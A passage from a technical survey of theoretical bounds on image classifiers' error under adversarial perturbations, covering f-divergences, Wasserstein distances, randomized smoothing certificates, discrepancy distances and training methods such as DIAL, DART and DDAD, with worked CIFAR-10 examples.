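This reasoning uses no divergence between clean and adversarial data, but it is of little use for ordinary image datasets. In the four datasets described earlier, images of different classes lie much more than 2ε apart, so no two are close enough to form a pair and the lower bound is zero. As far as those samples show, the errors under attack come from the classifiers and not from overlapping classes. Dohmatob also warns that the number of samples needed to estimate the share of pairs grows exponentially with the dimension.

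An upper bound avoids circularity if something other than the attack's result limits the divergence. In a randomised classifier, the added noise limits the divergence between the label distributions. For an ordinary deterministic classifier, a limit on the divergence of P_adv from P has to come from an argument about the data and the attack that does not assume the attack will fail.

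## When adversarial examples leave the support of the clean data

One way to bound the divergence without running an attack is to take its largest value over all attacks within the budget. For KL, chi-squared and the largest density ratio, this value is usually infinite. For total variation, it is often 1, the maximum possible, and a bound that adds 1 to an error rate is useless. The divergence can be this large even when the attack does no harm.

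### Data near a thin surface

Suppose all the clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and an attack lifts every point by 0.001. No attacked point remains on the axis, so total variation is 1, and KL and chi-squared are infinite. A lift of 1,000 would give the same values. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) reject these divergences for this reason in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. The objection is strongest for KL, which is infinite if any of the attacked probability leaves the support of the clean data, while total variation reaches 1 only if all of it does.

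Photographs may be in a similar position. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, but *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the images vary in only about 26 independent directions. If they lay exactly on a 26-dimensional surface, almost every perturbation would push them off it and KL would be infinite. Camera noise scatters the images around the surface, which makes KL finite but not small. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step in each of the 3,046 directions off the surface. A shift of 8 steps in one of these directions then adds 8²/2 = 32 nats to KL. A fixed random pattern that raises or lowers every colour value by 8 steps shifts the image by about 8 steps in each direction, so KL is nearly 100,000 nats.

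Total variation depends on how many inputs the attack moves. Projected gradient descent perturbs every image, including those whose label it fails to change. If the clean images lie on a thin surface and the attack moves them all off it, total variation is 1 even when the classifier withstands every perturbation. An attacker who moved only the images that become errors would reduce total variation to the share of images moved, but finding that share requires running the attack.

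### Many inputs sent to one point

Divergences can also be infinite when the clean data has a smooth density that covers the whole space. Suppose an attack moves a small region containing 1% of the clean data to a single point z. Then z has probability 0.01 under the adversarial distribution and 0 under the clean one, so KL, chi-squared and the largest ratio of adversarial to clean probability are all infinite, while total variation is only 0.01.

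To see how the divergences grow, put a small ball around z and record only whether an input falls inside it. If the ball has probability q in clean data and p under attack, the data-processing inequality gives

χ²(P_adv‖P) ≥ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

In the earlier example, with p = 1% and q = 10⁻⁶, the chi-squared divergence was about 100. With q = 10⁻¹², the right-hand side is about 10⁸, and it grows without bound as the ball shrinks. The corresponding lower bound on KL also grows without bound, but much more slowly, rising from 0.08 to 0.22 between the same two values of q.

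The strongest attack can make the divergence infinite without being designed to. Suppose the loss is higher at z than anywhere else within 2ε of z. The attack can move any input within ε of z to z, and every other point it could choose for that input is within 2ε of z, where the loss is lower. The strongest attack therefore moves every input within ε of z to z. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would stop a little short of z, so the divergence might be finite, but it would rise as the attack converged, with almost no change in the loss.

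If the clean data has a density, then for any perturbation budget above zero, some attack within the budget makes the chi-squared divergence between adversarial and clean data infinite. No finite limit on the divergence can therefore cover every attack within the budget. An attack that makes the divergence infinite may still cause no errors, because the classifier may be right on both the original inputs and the altered ones.

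### A small shift in 3,072 dimensions

The divergences can be enormous even when both distributions cover the whole space. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows an independent normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.25. The attack adds 8/255 to every value. This shift has Euclidean length s = (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, or almost seven standard deviations. For two normal distributions that differ only by a shift, every f-divergence depends on s/σ alone. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.)

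| Divergence | Formula | One colour value | All 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1 | 0.05 | 0.9995 |
| KL | s²/(2σ²) | 0.008 | 24 nats |
| Chi-squared | e^{s²/σ²} − 1 | 0.016 | 10²¹ |

Each colour value moves by only an eighth of a standard deviation, but KL adds over independent coordinates and 1 + χ² multiplies, so the total divergence can be large. At a KL of 24 nats, even the coin version of the KL bound allows a 100% error rate under attack whenever the clean error exceeds about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

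Some classifiers do fail this badly. Suppose all the images belong to class A, and a classifier predicts A whenever the average colour value is below a threshold halfway between the clean and attacked means. Averaging cancels most of the variation between colour values but none of the shift caused by the attack, so the error rate rises from 0.025% to 99.975%. A classifier that uses only one colour value loses at most 5 percentage points of accuracy. The divergence between the full images is the same for both classifiers, so a bound based on it must cover the first even when we are using the second.

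### Worst-case training that only changes weights

The support problem also limits what f-divergences can do in training. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a classifier against the worst distribution in some set around the training data. Hu, Niu and colleagues study the set of all distributions within an f-divergence δ of the data. For N training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, the adversary has to solve this problem:

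maximise (1/N) Σ r_i ℓ_i, subject to (1/N) Σ f(r_i) ≤ δ, (1/N) Σ r_i = 1 and r_i ≥ 0

The adversary can change only the weights r_i, not the images themselves, because the set excludes any distribution that puts probability on an image outside the training data. With KL divergence, the worst weights are proportional to e^{ℓ_i/γ}, where γ depends on δ, so the examples with the highest losses get the largest weights.

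As explained earlier, the classifier with the lowest clean zero-one error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu, Niu and colleagues prove a similar result for common smooth losses. If the classifier can be any function and training uses the true distribution, some solution of the worst-case problem gives the same labels as the classifier with the lowest possible clean error.

With two classes and a restricted family of classifiers, they show that any point where worst-case training settles is also one where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. When γ is 1, the weights turn the logistic loss ln(1 + e^{−m}) into the exponential loss e^{−m}, where m is the margin by which the classifier favours the right label. An example with a margin of −10 then has a loss of about 22,000 instead of 10, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate training.

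The rise in test error on MNIST described earlier was typical of the experiments. In all 12 comparisons, worst-case training led to a higher average test error than ordinary training. The difference ranged from 0.1 percentage points, which is within the noise, to 10.5 points on one version of a letter-recognition dataset.

This kind of training prepares a classifier for changes in how common the existing examples are. Protecting it against adversarial examples requires a set of distributions that includes inputs absent from the clean data. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) draws the same distinction and uses a Wasserstein distance instead.

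### Adding noise to the input

Normal noise has a positive density everywhere, so adding it to both clean and attacked inputs removes the support problem. Each clean input x becomes a normal distribution centred on x, and its attacked version x′ becomes one centred on x′. An f-divergence between two averages of distributions is at most the average of the divergences, so

D_f(P_adv with noise‖P with noise) ≤ average of D_f(noise around x′‖noise around x)

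The right-hand side depends only on the noise level σ and the sizes of the perturbations, through the formulas in the table above. It is finite even for thin surfaces and one-point attacks, and one can compute a limit on it from the perturbation budget without running the attack. But it may still be large. With σ = 0.25 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the limit on KL is again 24 nats. With the same σ and perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25, the limits fall to 0.5 nats for KL and 0.38 for total variation.

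The same comparison can certify individual predictions. A smoothed classifier adds noise to an input many times and returns the label that a base network gives most often. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) certifies such classifiers for any type of noise, without using the internals of the base network. *CRFL* (2021) sets out the main parts of this framework and adapts it to noise in a network's weights.

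1. Take the distribution of noisy copies of x as the reference.
2. Find the largest f-divergence from this reference to the noisy copies of any x′ within the budget.
3. Score each noisy copy 1 if the network gives it the top label, −1 if it gives the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. Find the lowest average score under any distribution within that divergence of the reference, which is a convex problem.
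4. If the lowest average is above 0, no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses the same scores and a general f-divergence, but adds noise to both the input and the network's weights.

With two labels, the calculation is short. If the top label has probability p around x, the prediction can change only if that probability falls to ½. The divergence between the two noise distributions must then be at least the divergence between a fair coin and a coin with probability p. For KL, this gives

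s²/(2σ²) ≥ −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

so the prediction is safe for every perturbation shorter than σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))). The next table gives the certified radius, the length below which no perturbation changes the prediction, for p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25.

| Comparison of the two noise distributions | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.33 |
| Hellinger | 0.36 |
| KL | 0.45 |
| Chi-squared | 0.45 |
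| Rényi, best order (about 1.4) | 0.48 |
| Full distributions | 0.58 |

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives radii for several of these divergences. It ranks chi-squared above KL, but only because its KL formula gives twice the correct value for this noise. With the correct value, the two radii are equal when there are two labels.

The last row is better because an f-divergence reduces the comparison to one number, and so has to allow for distributions that are not normal noise around any input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the worst case for the full distributions is a threshold on their likelihood ratio. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the problem in the same way, as a test of which distribution a sample came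 from. For normal noise, the ratio changes only along the line from x to x′, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that line. The top label then keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

which stays above ½ as long as s < σΦ⁻¹(p). According to *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, certificates of this last kind have performed better than those based on Rényi divergence.

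Because a certificate covers every attack within its radius, the smoothed classifier's worst-case error is at most the share of examples that it mislabels or cannot certify at the full budget. The full budget is hard to reach. Hayes estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image at 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 0.95 when σ is 0.25. The usual CIFAR-10 budget requires a radius of 1.74, and so a σ of at least 0.46, almost half of the colour range.

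Other noise distributions do not avoid this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers attacks that can change each colour value by up to a fixed amount. It proves that if noise protects every base classifier, then for at least 99% of the colour values, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the number of colour values. This is because the total variation between the noise and a shifted copy of it must stay small for every allowed shift.

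For example, suppose the noise must protect every prediction whose top label leads the runner-up by more than 50 percentage points, against attacks with a budget of 8/255. The theorem then requires a root-mean-square noise of at least 0.09 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Gaussian noise must be considerably larger than these minimums.

### Combining transport with an f-divergence

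A second remedy lets probability move as well as change weight. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, define

D^c(Q‖P) = smallest value of D_f(R‖P) + C(R, Q) over all distributions R

Here R is P with new weights, and C(R, Q) is the lowest average cost of moving R to Q, where moving an input from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). Either the reweighting or the move can be left out, so D^c is never larger than the f-divergence or the transport cost alone. For an attack, D^c is at most the average cost of the perturbations. If that average is finite, D^c is finite even when adversarial examples fall outside the support of P.

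With KL as the f-divergence, their duality result implies that for any λ > 0,

L_a ≤ λD^c(P_adv‖P) + λ ln E_P[e^{ℓ_λ/λ}], where ℓ_λ(x, y) = max over x′ of ℓ(h(x′), y) − λc(x, x′)

This is the earlier KL bound with the clean loss replaced by ℓ_λ, the maximum over attacks of the loss minus λ times the attack's cost.

Reweighting does not tighten the bound for an attack that only moves inputs, because transport alone can reach P_adv. For a given limit, it only adds distributions that the bound must cover. It helps in training by putting more weight on the examples that an attack harms most. Birrell and Ebrahimi tested it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images.

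| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| With transport | 84.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% | 47.8% |
| With transport and reweighting | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |

Reweighting raised accuracy under attack by about 2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 to 3.6 points. Applying it to ordinary adversarial training with transport produced a gain of only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

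Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the two steps in the opposite order. Their set contains every distribution Q for which some R lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the training data and KL(R‖Q) ≤ γ. Transport represents the attack, and KL represents the error from having a finite sample. They prove that the worst-case adversarial loss is at most the highest loss over this set, with the budget raised by some slack τ, with probability at least

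1 − e^{−nγ}(4/δ)^m

Here n is the number of training examples, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. In the version used for training, δ is τ divided by one more than the largest distance between two inputs.

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the default γ of 0.1 used by Liu, Wang and colleagues, this guarantee is vacuous. With a slack of 8/255, δ is at most 0.016, and the probability is above zero only if about 900 balls of that radius can cover all images. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the low dimension of image data keeps the number of balls manageable, but even halving a 26-dimensional cube along each dimension gives 67 million pieces.

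The training method also does not minimise the loss in the theorem. With KL in this order, Q can put up to 1 − e^{−γ} of its probability, or 9.5%, on inputs that R never produces. The highest loss over the set therefore includes the loss at the worst possible input, weighted by 9.5%. The training method leaves out this term and only reweights the adversarial examples it has found.

The method does reduce overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often falls after a certain number of epochs (passes through the training data). These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

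| Training method | Clean | 10-step attack, best epoch | 10-step attack, last epoch | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| With transport | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| With transport and KL | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

Adding KL helps at the last epoch, but the transport method is 1.3 points better at its best epoch. Much of the benefit could therefore come from stopping training earlier.

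An f-divergence can also keep the attacker from sending many inputs to one point. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, let the attacker choose a probability distribution over the ball around each input, and charge for its divergence from uniform noise. With KL and a charge of λ per nat, the attacker's best result at x is

λ ln E[e^{ℓ(h(x′), y)/λ}], with x′ uniform over the ball

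The attacker samples perturbed inputs with a density proportional to e^{ℓ/λ}, which favours high losses without putting positive probability on any single point. This makes training easier, but the resulting value never exceeds the true maximum over the ball, so it is not an upper bound on the worst-case adversarial loss. The perturbed inputs can also still leave the support of the clean distribution P, so the thin-surface problem remains.

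### Wasserstein distance and a Lipschitz loss

The third remedy drops density ratios altogether. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz with constant k, which means that moving an input by a distance s changes its loss by at most k × s. Then

L_a ≤ L + k × W(P_adv, P)

where W is the Wasserstein distance with labels held fixed. To prove this, match clean and attacked pairs in the cheapest way. The losses in each match differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, and averaging gives the bound. Since an attack moves no input further than ε, W is at most ε and the penalty at most kε. In the thin-surface example, lifting every point by 0.001 adds at most 0.001k.

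The problem is the size of the Lipschitz constant k. The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the classifier's boundary, so it has no finite k. Kumar and colleagues note that k becomes extremely large for deep networks.

Sinha and colleagues replace k with the behaviour of the loss around each example. For any attack with an average cost of at most ρ and any λ ≥ 0,

L_a ≤ λρ + E_P[ℓ_λ]

with the same ℓ_λ as before. If the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, a budget of ε corresponds to ρ = ε². For a loss that rises in a straight line with slope k, ℓ_λ exceeds the clean loss by k²/(4λ), and the best λ gives L + kε again. For a loss that is flat around most examples, the bound can be much lower.

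Computing ℓ_λ requires a maximum over x′, which is easy to find only if the loss is smooth and λ is larger than its greatest curvature. The expression inside the maximum then has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. Networks built from ReLU units are not smooth because each unit has a corner at zero, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative. On MNIST, their choice of λ met the condition for 98% of the training examples. Their method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, which require a smaller λ. They also give a version for finite samples, but concede that its error term may be too large for practical use in security-critical settings.

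Kumar and colleagues use noise to obtain a smooth error rate from any network. Like the randomised classifiers described earlier, theirs labels a single noisy copy of the input, so the total variation between the noise around x and around x′ limits the change in its chance of error. As a function of the distance s, this total variation is concave, so its average over all examples is at most its value at the average distance. If w is the Wasserstein distance between clean and attacked data, this gives

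L_a ≤ L + 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1

where L is now the clean error of the noisy classifier. The bound covers an attacker who changes some images a lot and others hardly at all, as long as the average stays within w. It is also cheap to compute, because estimating L takes one noisy copy per image instead of 100,000.

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, an average perturbation of 0.1 adds at most 16 percentage points to the error, and one of 0.25 adds at most 38. At 1.74, the largest Euclidean length that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, the penalty is 0.9995, as in the Gaussian example. Raising σ to 2 would reduce the penalty to 0.34, but that much noise would obscure an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1.

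## Distances that can be estimated from samples

The remedies in the last section use the perturbation budget and the amount of noise to calculate an upper bound on a distance. A more direct approach is to estimate the distance using samples of clean and attacked data. This fails for f-divergences between distributions of images, but it can work for distances that compare the distributions on fewer events.

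### Why samples do not reveal an f-divergence

The simplest way to estimate a distance from 10,000 clean images and 10,000 attacked ones is to treat each sample as a distribution that gives every image in it probability 1/10,000. The two samples have no image in common, so their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, but two separate samples of clean images would give the same values. Zhao gives the example of a normal distribution in many dimensions. A finite sample always has the largest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence from the distribution it came from, and even its Wasserstein distance stays well above zero when the sample size is any fixed power of the dimension.

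A better estimator of total variation doesn't help unless we assume something about the distributions. Suppose there are 10¹² possible images. In one case, clean and attacked data are both spread evenly over all of them, so total variation is 0. In another, the images are split at random into two halves, with clean data spread evenly over one half and attacked data over the other, so total variation is 1. If we draw 10,000 images from each distribution, the chance that any image appears twice is about 0.02% in either case. Without a repeat, we see 20,000 different images in random order and cannot tell which case we are in. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* cites a general theorem that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not determine total variation.

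### Comparing fewer events

Total variation compares the distributions on every event, including "the image is one of these 10,000". Restricting the comparison to a smaller collection of events, fixed before seeing the data, lets us estimate the distance from samples. With a million events and 10,000 images from each distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that every event's frequency in each sample is within about 0.03 of its true probability. The largest difference in frequency between the two samples is then within about 0.06 of the largest difference in probability.

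For a classifier, the useful events are the sets of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. The errors of h are the inputs where it disagrees with the correct labelling. Since nobody knows that labelling in full, one can let every classifier in a family H stand in for it. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define the discrepancy distance this way:

disc(P_adv, P) = max over h, h′ in H of ∣E_{P_adv}[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − E_P[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]∣

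With the zero-one loss, the discrepancy distance is the largest change in how often two classifiers of the family disagree. Ben-David and colleagues had already used twice this quantity, under the name "HΔH-divergence". If the loss lies between 0 and M, the discrepancy distance is at most M times the total variation. It can be zero even when the distributions differ. With linear predictors and the squared loss, for example, it depends only on the average products of pairs of coordinates, so it is zero for any two distributions that share those averages.

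An infinite family needs a measure of its richness. Mansour and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity, which tells how well the family can match random signs σ_i on the n inputs of a sample:

R̂ = (2/n) × average over signs of max over h in H of ∣Σ σ_i h(x_i)∣

For two samples of size n and the zero-one loss, their results give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

disc(P_adv, P) ≤ disc(samples) + 4(R̂_clean + R̂_adv) + 6√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

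With 10,000 images in each sample and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.09. The complexity term can be much larger. If the family can produce any labelling of the sample, each R̂ is about 1 and the complexity term is about 8, while the distance itself cannot exceed 1. Mansour and colleagues note that a better constant would halve this term. Large image networks can fit even random labels, so the bound is vacuous for them.

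Zhao states a similar requirement in terms of the number of parameters. Estimating a distance to within ε using discriminators with N parameters takes on the order of N/ε² examples, times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and constants, for ε = 0.1 a discriminator with 500 parameters needs about 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and one with 11 million parameters needs more than a billion.

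A rich family also makes the distance large. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (DIAL) reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 95.43% of clean test images and none of the attacked ones. One of DIAL's networks correctly labels 89.59% of the clean images and 88.60% of the images perturbed against an ordinary network. The two networks therefore disagree on at most 15% of clean images and at least 88.6% of attacked ones. For any family that contains both networks, the discrepancy distance is at least the difference between these rates, 0.736.

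### Restricted f-divergences

The same restriction works for any f-divergence. Let f*(s) be the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0, called the convex conjugate of f. By this definition f(r) ≥ ur − f*(u) for every number u. If we let u depend on x and average over clean data, we get

D_f(P_adv‖P) ≥ E_{P_adv}[u] − E_P[f*(u)]

The best possible u makes this an equality. If we search only some of the functions u, the highest value we find can't exceed the divergence.

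*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* searches the functions u(x) = ℓ(h(x), h′(x)), takes the absolute value of the right-hand side, and wrongly states that the result still lies below the full divergence. For example, the KL divergence, for which f*(s) = e^{s−1}, is 0 between two identical distributions. If h′ = h, the loss between the two classifiers is 0 everywhere, so the right-hand side is 0 − e^{−1} ≈ −0.37, and its absolute value exceeds the divergence. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, trace the error to the absolute value.

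Dropping the absolute value restores the inequality but breaks the bound on the loss. Since f*(s) is never less than s, the right-hand side is at most E_{P_adv}[u] − E_P[u], which is the gap the bound should limit from above. The training method in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* omits the absolute value, so the paper's theory and algorithm use different quantities.

Wang and Mao fix this by also searching over a scale t and a shift α, with u = t × ℓ(h, h′) + α. Their distance is at most the full f-divergence because u is still restricted. With the zero-one loss, ℓ(h, h′) is a single bit recording whether h and h′ disagree, and every function of a bit has the form t × bit + α. The restricted f-divergence is therefore the largest f-divergence between two coins, one landing heads as often as h and h′ disagree under attack and the other as often as they disagree on clean data. In the CIFAR-10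 example, the two networks alone give a lower bound of 1.3 nats on the restricted KL.

For a loss between 0 and 1, Wang and Mao prove

L_a(h) ≤ L(h) + √(2 × restricted KL) + λ*, with λ* = min over h* in H of [L(h*) + L_a(h*)]

The penalty could be half as large, because the difference between the two coins is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. The new term λ* is the loss of the classifier that does best on both distributions together. It appears because the distance compares h only with other members of the family, not with the correct labels. Under the shared-labelling assumption, λ* is zero if the family contains the correct labelling function.

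The sample terms resemble those for the discrepancy distance, except that the complexities are multiplied by the best scale t. For KL, the best t is the logarithm of the ratio between the two coins' odds, or about 3.8 for the two networks. The estimate needs more data when the distributions differ more.

### The four terms in DIAL's bound

DIAL adapts a theorem by Mansour and colleagues. Let h_c be the family's best classifier on clean data and h_a its best on attacked data. For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality,

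L_a(h) ≤ L_a(h_a) + E_P[ℓ(h, h_c)] + E_P[ℓ(h_c, h_a)] + disc(P_adv, P)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_a(h_a) | the lowest loss that any classifier in the family reaches on the attacked data |
| E_P[ℓ(h, h_c)] | how much h differs from the best clean classifier on clean data |
| E_P[ℓ(h_c, h_a)] | how much the two best classifiers differ from each other on clean data |
| disc(P_adv, P) | the discrepancy distance |

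The proof uses the triangle inequality twice.

1. The loss of h under attack is at most E_{P_adv}[ℓ(h, h_a)] + L_a(h_a).
2. Moving the first of these averages from attacked to clean data costs at most disc(P_adv, P).
3. On clean data, the loss between h and h_a is at most the loss between h and h_c plus the loss between h_c and h_a.

DIAL calls the third term in the table a trade-off, because it is large when doing well under attack requires different answers on clean data. Together with L_a(h_a), it takes the place of λ* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, L_a(h) ≤ L(h) + disc(P_adv, P) + λ*. Mansour and colleagues compare the two bounds for a family with a single classifier, where theirs gives L_a + disc and the older one gives 2L + L_a + disc.

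Training cannot change h_a or h_c. When P_adv is fixed, h_a only has to be right on inputs that an attacker perturbed against h. It may fail when the attacker targets h_a itself, so DIAL goes too far in describing it as the optimal robust function. For example, the DIAL network above correctly classifies 88.60% of the images perturbed against an ordinary network, but only 54.31% when the same 20-step attack targets it directly.

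### Training with reversed gradients

To bring the clean and adversarial distributions closer, DIAL adds a second output to an ordinary network. The inner layers compute features, a label classifier predicts the class from them, and a domain classifier predicts whether the image was clean (0) or attacked (1). The training loss is

label loss on clean images + λ × loss on attacked images − r × loss of the domain classifier

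The loss on attacked images is either cross-entropy or the KL divergence between the predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. (This λ is a weight, unrelated to λ*.)

The minus sign applies only to the layers that compute the features. A gradient-reversal layer between these layers and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. One pass therefore trains the domain classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart and trains the feature layers to make them harder to distinguish. The factor r starts small and grows during training.

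DIAL beat its baselines in most comparisons, but usually by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.75% for the KL version and 53.08% for TRADES, which is the same method without the domain classifier. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 45.25% with standard adversarial training to 51.00% with DIAL. The cross-entropy version had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than standard adversarial training (89.59% against 85.10%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.85% against 51.52%).

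Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, rely on the discriminator more heavily. They start from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, applied to features, and repeat three steps:

1. Train the features and the label classifier on clean images only.
2. Train a discriminator to separate clean features from attacked ones. It also receives the class, so it compares like with like.
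3. Train the features so that the discriminator takes attacked features for clean ones.

The method never trains the label classifier on attacked images, which Bashivan and colleagues see as an advantage. They argue that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case adversarial loss, because the attack used in training may miss the most harmful perturbation. They say their method minimises "a conservative upper bound" and so should generalise better to unseen attacks.

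The first half of this argument is right, but it also applies to their method, whose attacked features come from the same kind of imperfect attack. They also treat the last term of the bound as a constant. It is constant for fixed features, but step 3 changes the features, and matching them without regard to class can increase that term. Giving the discriminator the class protects against this. A third problem affects every method of this kind, and this method has no protection against it.

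### A discriminator gives a lower estimate

Suppose a discriminator sees equal numbers of clean and attacked examples and classifies a fraction a of them correctly. No discriminator can have an expected accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so TV is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% on fresh data therefore gives a lower bound of 0.8. An accuracy of 50% gives only the trivial bound of 0, and doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better discriminator might have reached 90% on the same data.

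An upper bound on the loss requires an upper limit on the distance, but the estimate from a trained discriminator can be lower than the true distance. Training may not find the best discriminator in its family, and a discriminator outside the family may be better.

The second shortfall, searching over single classifiers instead of pairs, matters even if we only want the discrepancy distance. Suppose the features are single numbers, equal to −1 or +1 for clean images and 0 for all attacked ones. A discriminator with one threshold identifies at most 75% of examples correctly, which gives an estimated distance of 0.5. But two classifiers with thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5 disagree on every attacked image and on no clean one, so the discrepancy is 1. Bashivan and colleagues note in passing that the equality becomes an inequality when the search covers single classifiers, but they still describe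 the result as an upper bound.

Zhao notes that a restricted distance can be small because the distributions are close or because the discriminators are too weak to tell them apart. Feature-matching methods make the second explanation more likely, because they train the features specifically so that one discriminator can't distinguish the distributions.

In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) in effect tested whether a lower distance estimate from a discriminator means that the distributions are closer. They worked on ordinary domain adaptation, without attacks, and trained the discriminator to reach weights where small changes have little effect on its loss. It then separated the two domains less accurately, so its estimate of the distance fell. Accuracy on the target domain should have risen if the distributions had really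 moved closer, but it fell, and it fell further the more they smoothed the discriminator.

Feature matching can still be useful in training. When a discriminator finds a difference between clean and adversarial features, training can adjust the features to reduce it, and DIAL's gains suggest that this helps. But a low divergence estimate at the end of training does not prove that the true divergence is low.

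### DART and the worst attack on a sample

In all the bounds so far in this section, P_adv comes from one attack. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, instead take the maximum over every way of perturbing a sample within the budget. Their setting has two domains, such as photographs with labels and sketches without, and they want a classifier that withstands attacks on the second. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the family,

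L_max(h) on the target ≤ sample loss on the source + max over perturbed targets of [d + 2γ] + error term

The term d is the HΔH-divergence between the source sample and the perturbed target sample, and γ is the smallest total loss of any one classifier on both. If source and target are the same distribution, the bound applies to attacks on clean data. The error term shrinks roughly as √(V ln n/n), where V is the larger of two measures of the classifier family's richness, one for ordinary data and one for data under attack.

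Because the maximum covers all attacks, the bound limits the worst-case loss and holds for every classifier at once, but the distance is larger. The HΔH-divergence can reach 2, and it enters here without the factor ½ it has in the original bound. For a family of classifiers that can detect some perturbation pattern, the bound is far above 1.

Computing γ would mean training a separate classifier at every step, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the losses of the current classifier. The right-hand side then becomes

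3 × sample loss on the source + max over perturbed targets of [d + 2 × loss on the perturbed target] + error term

This contains twice the adversarial loss on the target sample, which would bound the left-hand side even without the divergence. Including d therefore does not strengthen the final inequality as a guarantee.

The divergence helps in training because the target domain has no labels. DART uses labels guessed by a model, and some of these are wrong. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 for three pairs of domains.

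| Source and target | Without the divergence | Without the loss on guessed labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to MNIST | 90.8% | 81.2% | 98.2% |
| Synthetic digits to MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 44.8% | 53.3% | 66.5% |
| Photographs to sketches | 76.1% | 60.6% | 79.5% |

DART had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in 35 of the 46 pairs that Wang and colleagues tested. They tuned every method on a small labelled set from the target domain, which someone with no target labels could not do.

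### DDAD's bound and its kernel distance

Zhang and colleagues designed DDAD for the case where the labels are known and the classifier is already trained. Their theorem covers two classes and the zero-one loss. It is the input-only bound mentioned earlier, which adds twice the total variation to the clean loss and relies on the shared-labelling assumption.

Zhang and colleagues stress that their bound has no extra constant, unlike those from domain adaptation. They argue that a term such as λ* could stay large, in which case reducing the distance might not reduce the loss. But λ* is needed partly because a restricted distance doesn't compare h with the correct labels. Their DDAD theorem avoids the constant by using total variation, which can't be estimated from samples.

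The method itself therefore uses another distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two images are. With x and x′ drawn from clean data and z and z′ from attacked data,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

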